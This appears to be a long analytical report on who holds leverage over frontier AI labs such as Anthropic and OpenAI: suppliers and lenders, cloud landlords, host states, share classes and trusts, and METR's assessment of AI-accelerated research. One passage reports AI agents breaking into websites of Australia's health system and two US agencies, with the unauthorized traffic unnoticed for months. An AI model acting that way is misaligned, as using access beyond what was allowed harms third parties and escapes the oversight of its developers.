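Suppliers have lent Anthropic money and promised to cover some of its debts, so they would also lose money if it failed. Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Epoch AI reports that Google and Broadcom have also promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data center company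 that works with it, stops paying. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders.

OpenAI is in a similar position with Microsoft, which owns part of the company. In the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examines, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

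These ties give suppliers some influence over AI developers, because suppliers can attach conditions to their funding. Google, for example, can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. That condition rewards fast growth but does not encourage caution.

### If a large provider withdrew

In the hypothetical timetable below, a provider that supplies 30 percent of a lab's compute gives 90 days' notice, as SpaceX can. The lab splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI roughly did in 2025.

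In the first week, nothing stops running. Managers decide what to give up, and most of the loss probably falls on research because customers bring in money. For example, a lab might split 100 units of compute evenly between customers and research. If it loses 30 units and keeps 50 for customers, research drops from 50 units to 20, a cut of 60 percent.

**In weeks 2 to 4**, the lab copies its weights and data out of the provider's data centers. It asks every other supplier for capacity and pays short-term prices for whatever it finds. Engineers begin adapting its software to other chips, and any training run that cannot finish in time has to pause and resume elsewhere.

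**In weeks 5 to 12,** customers start to notice tighter usage limits and slower responses, and some switch to a competitor. The provider offers the space to new tenants, possibly including the lab's rivals.

In week 13, the provider shuts off access. If it had given no notice, the lab would have lost access on the first day, with no time to move anything, and some services would have failed immediately.

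Replacement capacity arrives gradually between months 4 and 18. Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a full recovery could take that long, and the lab's next model would probably be late.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That covers spare capacity, software changes and slower service, but apparently not the value of delayed research. SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion in rent for each month the chips sat idle, so its losses would match Anthropic's after roughly two and a half to four months. If SpaceX could find a new tenant within a few weeks, withdrawing the chips would cost it little. PitchBook made the estimate before Anthropic's later deals with SpaceX, so both sides probably have more at stake now.

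If Amazon withdrew, it would lose about $11 billion a year in minimum payments and probably face a lawsuit. But while compute is scarce, it could rent the same chips to another customer. A cloud company's threat to cut off a lab is therefore strongest when compute is scarce, which is also when the lab would find it hardest to get a replacement.

### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

A lab can weaken the threat by spreading its work across providers. In the example above, losing a provider with a 30 percent share cut research by 60 percent. Losing one with a 15 percent share would cut it by 30 percent, to 35 units. A lab that relied on one provider for everything would have to close its service if it lost that provider.

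Anthropic has gone further than most companies in using different kinds of chips. It runs models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, with software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Building that software took years of significant investment, according to the filing that Forlini describes. A lab that started this work only after a cloud company told it to leave would be too late.

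Diversification has limits. Trainium chips come from Amazon, so a lab that breaks with Amazon loses those chips as well as the data centers. Switching works only if other suppliers have spare capacity. The big cloud companies are also all American, so using four of them doesn't protect a lab from an order that Washington gives to all four. Anthropic Direct reduces Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies as landlords, but Broadcom and Google help finance it, so Anthropic becomes partly dependent on them as creditors instead.

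### Who can block the buildings

The International Energy Agency projects strong growth in data centers' demand for electricity, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). Where that demand grows faster than the local grid, new customers wait longer for connections and utilities have to spend more on the network, which can raise prices.

A grid operator can refuse or delay a connection, a regulator can set the price, and a local government can refuse to let anyone build. Marciniak describes several cases. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centers because their fast growth was affecting the whole power system. Ohio introduced special tariffs so that large users bear more of the risk of building infrastructure for them. In parts of London, where data centers compete for limited grid capacity, developers have had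 to delay new housing. In Chile, where residents of the dry Santiago region have fought over water use, an environmental court required the review of one project to consider the effects of climate change.

Local opposition has stopped some data center plans in the United States too. In August 2025 the Tucson, Arizona, city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed large data center after residents objected to how much water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside city limits, with a design that needed less water.

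The Tucson case shows that local vetoes give little leverage over a lab, because they delay a building or move it, and the lab can train the same model elsewhere. Marciniak notes that a few very large customers can shape a region's energy planning while choosing among many regions. Companies can also avoid the grid. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will use their own gas-fired generators.

Communities can win money, however. Anthropic has publicly promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. A town has the most bargaining power before construction. Afterwards, the utility has reason to keep a customer with a 20-year contract connected.

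Refusals would matter much more if many places refused at once. If grid operators in most of the suitable regions limited new connections, total compute would grow more slowly, and the limit would affect every lab there. Their only obvious way around it would be to build in countries with spare power.

### Host states and the Gulf

A national government can do much more to a data center than a town can. It can cut the power, change the law after construction, or seize the machines.

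The Gulf states are attractive hosts because they have plenty of energy and capital and can approve projects quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, inside a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. If the whole campus were running today and serving a single lab, that lab would find the capacity very hard to replace.

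Even so, the host's leverage would be limited. Advanced chips need American export licenses, so Washington could stop the site from expanding or replacing old hardware. A government that seized a data center would get the chips but not the staff who know how to train a frontier model, and no foreign lab would want to build there again. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most states can realistically control how they run models and handle data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Hosting a large site does little to help a state train such models unless it also gets the know-how.

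### What would change this leverage by 2036

Nearly every cloud contract that Anthropic has disclosed will have ended by 2036. The first SpaceX deal runs to 2029, the Google and Microsoft deals to 2033, and the Amazon deal to April 2036. The terms of new contracts will depend on how scarce compute is when the two sides negotiate.

Compute could become scarcer for the leading AI labs. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI, so a lab that loses a supplier can try to outbid one of them. But the top labs' compute is growing faster than the world total, and they may take a much larger share of it within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world builds new capacity, and a lab would find it harder to replace a lost supplier. Hyperscalers are on course to spend about $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over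 $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and that spending seems unlikely to accelerate much further.

If the investment boom ended, cloud companies would have empty data centers and nobody to rent them to, so threats to evict a lab would lose their force. But the labs might not be able to pay. Anthropic's schedule implies commitments averaging about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. It has a cushion, because it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and then raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said it plans for a scenario in which demand grows slowly.

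A lab that still couldn't pay would have to ask its suppliers for relief, and they could demand concessions such as exclusive rights to sell its models. The cloud companies would then have less power to stop the lab but more influence over its decisions, which they would probably use to recover their money.

There are few signs yet that investors are losing interest in the labs. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on their first day of trading, while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). One day of trading is weak evidence about the next ten years, though. Marciniak compares the present boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which left useful infrastructure behind after prices fell. If AI investment collapsed in the same way, surviving labs could probably rent compute cheaply,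 and new ones could enter the market.

By 2036, the leading independent labs will probably be able to survive losing any single cloud company. Anthropic is already close to that point, and the others have the same reasons to prepare. The hyperscalers as a group will probably still own most of the world's AI compute, but they could use that position against a lab only if they acted together, which antitrust law discourages, or if a government ordered them to.

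## Investors, founders and boards

Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and probably owned close to 30 percent of the company between them shortly before it went public in November 2026. Neither has an ordinary vote on who runs it, because Anthropic's share structure separates ownership from control. Most of its rivals have similar arrangements.

### How money and votes come apart

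A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. A company can issue some shares with fewer votes than others, or none. If a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, with a tenth of the shares.

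According to data cited in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Large investors have opposed the practice for years, but they keep buying these companies' shares. Technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, though this may only mean that the strongest companies can insist on such terms.

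A contract can give somebody the right to appoint directors regardless of how many shares they own, or cap how much of the company an investor may buy. A Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose written into its charter. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to force them to, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors strike that balance.

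### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only one of them is for sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and other investors | yes | one per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, except where the law requires them |
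| F (one share) | a company that the seven co-founders own | none | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | employees other than the founders | none | certain limited matters |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, kept the main governance terms of the October filing. The shares began trading on Nasdaq two days later. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit duties. Any such discount is hard to see, since Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above the amendment's $70 to $78 range, and they opened at $111.50, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at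 open in record Nasdaq debut*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a small stake for a founder. Before the S-1 filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put it at about 2 percent. According to the S-1, each founder holds about 240 million shares. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by a block of 846.8 million that Lichtenberg describes as about 5 percent of the company. That puts each founder's stake closer to 1.4 percent. Together the seven founders own about 10 percent of the company and cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

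A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so with all seven present Amodei needs three others. Divided evenly, the share's 50.1 percent of the votes comes to about 7 percent per founder, five times Amodei's economic stake. If no majority forms, the share's votes split the way the Class A votes do, and the public shareholders effectively decide. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give outside investors more power than they could win by campaigning.

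Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, but giving shares away does not weaken their votes. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away as much as 98 percent and still have a vote. If all seven gave away 98 percent, they would together own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic and still control its general shareholder votes.

### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

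The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, four of which were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three.

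Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can urge their four directors to stop it and can replace any who refuse. The four then have the votes to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), had seen no explicit rule that sends such release decisions to the board. The trustees would have to find out in time and start the process themselves.

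The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed only three sitting directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since a resignation in May. Dario and Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors held the other three seats, so the board could tie three to three, and the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust would have had to fill the vacant seat before it could use its power.

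Fortune (2026) reports that before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In the new structure, the founders can overrule it if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support that reading, since none of the four is an AI researcher.

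The trust is most useful when a dispute divides the founders from their staff, or the founders from one another. If the founders and the employees both want to release a model, the trust can delay the release and make the disagreement public, but probably cannot block the release permanently. Frazier described the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their successors.

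### What Amazon and Google get for their money

Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026, and a contract capped its stake at 15 percent, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon does not disclose its percentage, but Nolan cites estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Sales of new shares have probably diluted both stakes since then.

Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer would still belong to the group capped at 49.9 percent, so trading these shares cannot produce control.

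Threatening to sell shares is not much use either. At the debut value reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), Google's 14 percent stake is worth $210 billion. If Google sold its shares and the price fell by a tenth, Google would lose about $21 billion, while Anthropic would lose no cash. Amazon and Google have much more influence as landlords, chip suppliers and lenders than as shareholders, and owning shares makes them less willing to use that influence.

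### OpenAI in 2023 and today

The best-known test of a board's power over a frontier lab came at OpenAI in 2023. A nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no vote on the board. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis had put in doubt. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. According to Stokel-Walker, a later independent review concluded that he was removed because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern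 about AI safety. The episode therefore does not show how a board would fare in a dispute about a dangerous model.

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but that power failed because they could not keep the staff without him. If the staff had left, the lab would have been worth very little to the nonprofit's mission or to anyone else. The employees had another employer to go to within days, though neither they nor Microsoft had any legal right to choose the chief executive.

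OpenAI reorganized its commercial business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it. In an agreement with California's attorney general, the company confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. So at OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the body that chooses the board does not need to own a majority of the shares.

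The agreement also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Anthropic trustees have no veto this direct. But the committee has to step in to use this power, because the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses the risks.

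Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where the prospect of profit is hard to ignore. OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board for this reason. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

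The arrangement may not outlast OpenAI's plans to go public. An expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure lowered the price investors would pay.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

At every one of these companies the board formally appoints the chief executive. What matters is who chooses the board.

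| Company | Chief executive | Who chooses the board | Can anyone dismiss him against his wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | the trust (four seats), the founders (three seats) | yes, if the trust's four directors agree |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | the OpenAI Foundation | yes, though he survived the only attempt |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Musk, through a majority of the votes | in practice, no |
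| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through a majority of the votes | in practice, no |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through about half the votes | yes, by the two founders |

A founder with a majority of votes can replace directors who oppose him, so no shareholder vote at SpaceX or Meta can slow AI development unless Musk or Zuckerberg agrees. Anthropic's founders have less control than either man. At Alphabet, the founders no longer run the company, and Pichai, who does, is an employee. DeepMind's leaders answer to Pichai, who has to weigh their research against the search and advertising businesses that pay for it.

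### What investors can still do

Investors have the most leverage just before they invest, when they can attach conditions such as Google's revenue targets. But a lab with many eager investors can turn down conditions from any one of them. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share. They could have tried to refuse, but evidently enough of them preferred a stake without control to a fight with the people who made the stake valuable.

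Anthropic's record share sale makes its next funding round a distant concern, but other labs still depend on investors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, appeared alongside news that Meta was considering selling a record $95 billion in shares to pay for AI. Zuckerberg could ignore the new shareholders' votes, but he would still need investors to buy the shares.

Lenders have more dependable leverage. A loan contract can forbid a borrower to take on more debt or require it to keep a minimum amount of cash, and a borrower that breaks the terms may have to repay early. Labs are borrowing more. Anthropic was arranging a credit line of more than $10 billion before it listed, up from $2.5 billion the year before, and OpenAI had available credit above $5 billion, according to The Next Web. These sums are modest next to Anthropic's cash, but they would matter if that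 cash ran low.

A falling share price reduces what an AI company can raise by selling new shares and lowers the value of its employees' pay, much of which is in stock. Researchers who expect the stock to keep falling can move to a rival, taking their know-how with them. The fall does not take money out of the company's accounts, and at Anthropic it cannot lead to a hostile takeover while the Class F share exists.

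Going public changes how employees' shares affect their leverage. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Employees who have sold enough to be rich no longer need the share price to rise. Some will find it easier to leave, and others to object to a decision they think is reckless.

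### Whether capital would let a lab slow down

People often argue that a lab that slowed down for safety would lose its investors, so its leaders don't really control the decision. Others reply that founders with a majority of the votes can ignore investors. Anthropic's finances allow a rough test of both claims.

By Rijo's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $70 billion a year, slightly more than its revenue of about $68 billion. If it stopped developing new frontier models and half its customers left at once, its revenue would drop to $34 billion a year. With spending unchanged, it would lose about $36 billion in the first year. After the share sale it had roughly $210 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would easily cover the loss.

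The later years would be much harder, because Anthropic's compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, at least $83 billion more than its reduced revenue. The remaining $174 billion would cover that gap for about two more years, so in this hypothetical case Anthropic could operate for around three years in total without new money. It could extend this by renting out compute it no longer needed, if compute stayed scarce, but it might also lose more than half its customers, and then the money would run out sooner.

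So shareholders could not prevent a one-year pause at Anthropic, and the company could pay for one. A five-year pause would probably need new money or the consent of its suppliers. The argument that capital rules out slowing down depends on treating these two cases as the same. It applies better to a lab with less cash, and OpenAI's and SpaceX's finances may be quite different.

The founders' own wealth is a weaker constraint than it seems. At the first day's closing price of just over $97, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $23 billion. If a pause halved the price, the founder would lose about $12 billion on paper, but a founder who keeps the pledge to give away 80 percent would personally lose only about $2.3 billion of that. Most of the loss would fall on charities, which may well influence a founder who expects them to do much good.

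Founder control protects only what the founders want to do, and Anthropic's founders show little sign of wanting to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company treats pacing in its filing as something the whole industry would have to do, and warns that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The same protection lets Musk or Zuckerberg speed up against the wishes of every other shareholder. A regulator or safety group could change a lab's course by persuading one person or a handful, but may have nobody else to appeal to if they refuse.

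### What changes by 2036

Anthropic's Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. If each founder independently has a 50 percent chance of leaving by 2036, the chance that five or more leave is about 23 percent. It is 65 percent if each has a 70 percent chance of leaving, and 3 percent if each has a 30 percent chance.

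OpenAI's record supports the higher figures, since only three of its eleven original founders were still there in August 2024, less than nine years after it began. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together much better so far. But their departures would not be independent, because a serious quarrel could push several out at once. A chance of about one in four that the share lapses by 2036 seems reasonable, though this estimate is very uncertain.

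Outside investors would get to elect only the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL, the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so winning those seats could take several annual elections. The trust would keep its majority because its share has no expiry date, and its five trustees, who choose their own successors, would benefit most.

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, which generally convert to ordinary shares when sold or donated. Page and Brin together hold only slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet, so fairly modest sales or gifts could end their majority before 2036. Zuckerberg has a larger margin at Meta and will be only 52 in 2036, when Musk will be 65. Each will probably lose control of his company only if he chooses to give it up or dies.

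A crash could shift power much faster than departures. In an American bankruptcy, creditors come before shareholders, and a court can approve the sale of the company's assets to pay them. The founders' special share has no claim on those assets. A lab's most valuable assets would include its model weights, and the buyer might be a rival with no trust and no public benefit duty. Before its listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, but notice would do little to stop a sale to repay creditors.

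The US government might gain leverage over a frontier lab by rescuing it from financial trouble. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat and with a promise to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. In exchange for rescuing a lab, officials could ask for a similar share with a veto over selling its model weights or releasing a model. Such a rescue is not the most likely future for any particular lab, but it could happen after a single bad year if the government considered the lab too important to lose.

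## What the labs know that others do not

A government that rescued a frontier lab, or a rival that bought one out of bankruptcy, would get its contracts and model weights but might not get the people who know how to build the next model. Labs also have leverage because they have models that no outsider can use and training methods that no rival has seen.

### What the labs keep inside

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's own index of general capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

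Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in its August risk report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have built it for internal work, or may think releasing it would be too dangerous or help competitors too much. A lab that holds a model back gives up revenue, but its own researchers can use the model while rivals cannot.

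Outsiders also misjudge how labs train their models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. So an official who counts a lab's chips could badly underestimate what the lab can build.

Labs sometimes know about accidents before anyone else. OpenAI learned in August that one of its AI agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, through a public mailbox (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). But labs can also miss what their own systems do. The independent lab Transluce, not OpenAI, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of two US agencies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's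 engineers saw unauthorized traffic from other test agents in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

Governments and companies that rely on a lab's models find it hard to punish the lab. Segal notes that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defense work, while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. This dependence is strongest when no other lab has a comparable model. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the same model score, 174, in Parekh's (2026) comparison in *AI*, so a customer of either lab could switch to the other after some work on its software. One lab alone can't demand much from a large customer, but several labs that refused the same request would be hard to replace.

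### AI research automation as a feedback loop

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. A model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and analyzes the results. The lab uses what it learns to train a better model, which then does the next round of research faster.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use that compute.

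Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from more compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast, because they have to supply their usual half plus all the extra progress. If methods normally supply two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, since some of the speed-up may have other causes.

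Developing better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so with a fixed amount of compute, research output grows with the square root of labor. Doubling output therefore takes four times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labor. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic today, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

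Thomas Kwa, also at METR, thinks AI speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding, though some colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that half, even instant coding could at most double their output. If this describes Anthropic, its doubled pace is hard to explain by faster coding alone. Either AI also helps its researchers decide what to test and interpret the results, or AI accounts for less of the faster progress than METR thinks.

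### When the loop would widen a lead

Faster research does not by itself put more months between a leader and its rivals. Suppose each of two labs makes one unit of progress a year until its models reach a certain level, after which its pace doubles. The second lab is six months behind, so it trails by half a unit when the leader reaches that level. Over the next six months the leader gains one unit and the follower gains half a unit, which doubles the gap to one unit. The follower's pace then doubles too, so the gap stays at one unit and the follower is still six months behind.

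If better models keep making research faster, the capability gap keeps growing even though the follower is never more than six months behind. The delay gets longer only if an equally capable model speeds up the follower's research less, perhaps because the follower has less compute for experiments.

The delay could shorten if the leader runs out of easy ideas first, if its staff leave for the follower, or if it sells access to a model that the follower uses for its own research. Releasing a strong model brings in money but gives rivals some of the same speed-up, which is one reason to release the best models late or never.

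It is unclear whether one lab gains more from automation than the others. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects that Anthropic gets a larger speed-up than OpenAI because Anthropic's best internal models are better at engineering. A reader replied that OpenAI's public models are better at difficult engineering and mathematics, while Claude can work longer on routine tasks without stopping.

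### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

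The main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth rate of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
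| The same with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

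METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without automation. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration on its index to April 2024, about when labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that earlier speed-up.

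METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

Without internal data, outsiders would have seen less of the speed-up in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from public models alone could support the view that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

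Mowshowitz warns that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason to take that forecast seriously. But the extrapolation assumes that each speed-up will produce another at least as large, and one year of data cannot establish that. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument.

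### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects the pace of progress to double over a year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling.

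In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed the twofold threshold by then.

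*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's S-1 filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it said that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

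Using forecasts makes sense because benchmarks show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not said which models it expects or how much it expects them to speed up its research, so outsiders cannot test its forecasts. An evaluator with more information might still disagree. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's published evidence did not support its February conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no." METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

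Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for records of all critical development work, AI monitoring of both staff and AI systems, stronger security, and more testing of its models' behavior. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its board could insist on stricter measures. Investors could sue if Anthropic misled them about the threshold, but securities law doesn't require the company to be cautious.

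### Researchers who can leave or refuse

A lab's researchers can stop work that its managers want, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they threatened to leave and the dismissed chief executive returned. A single resignation has much less effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads the team that tests its alignment methods, said the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10 percent and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

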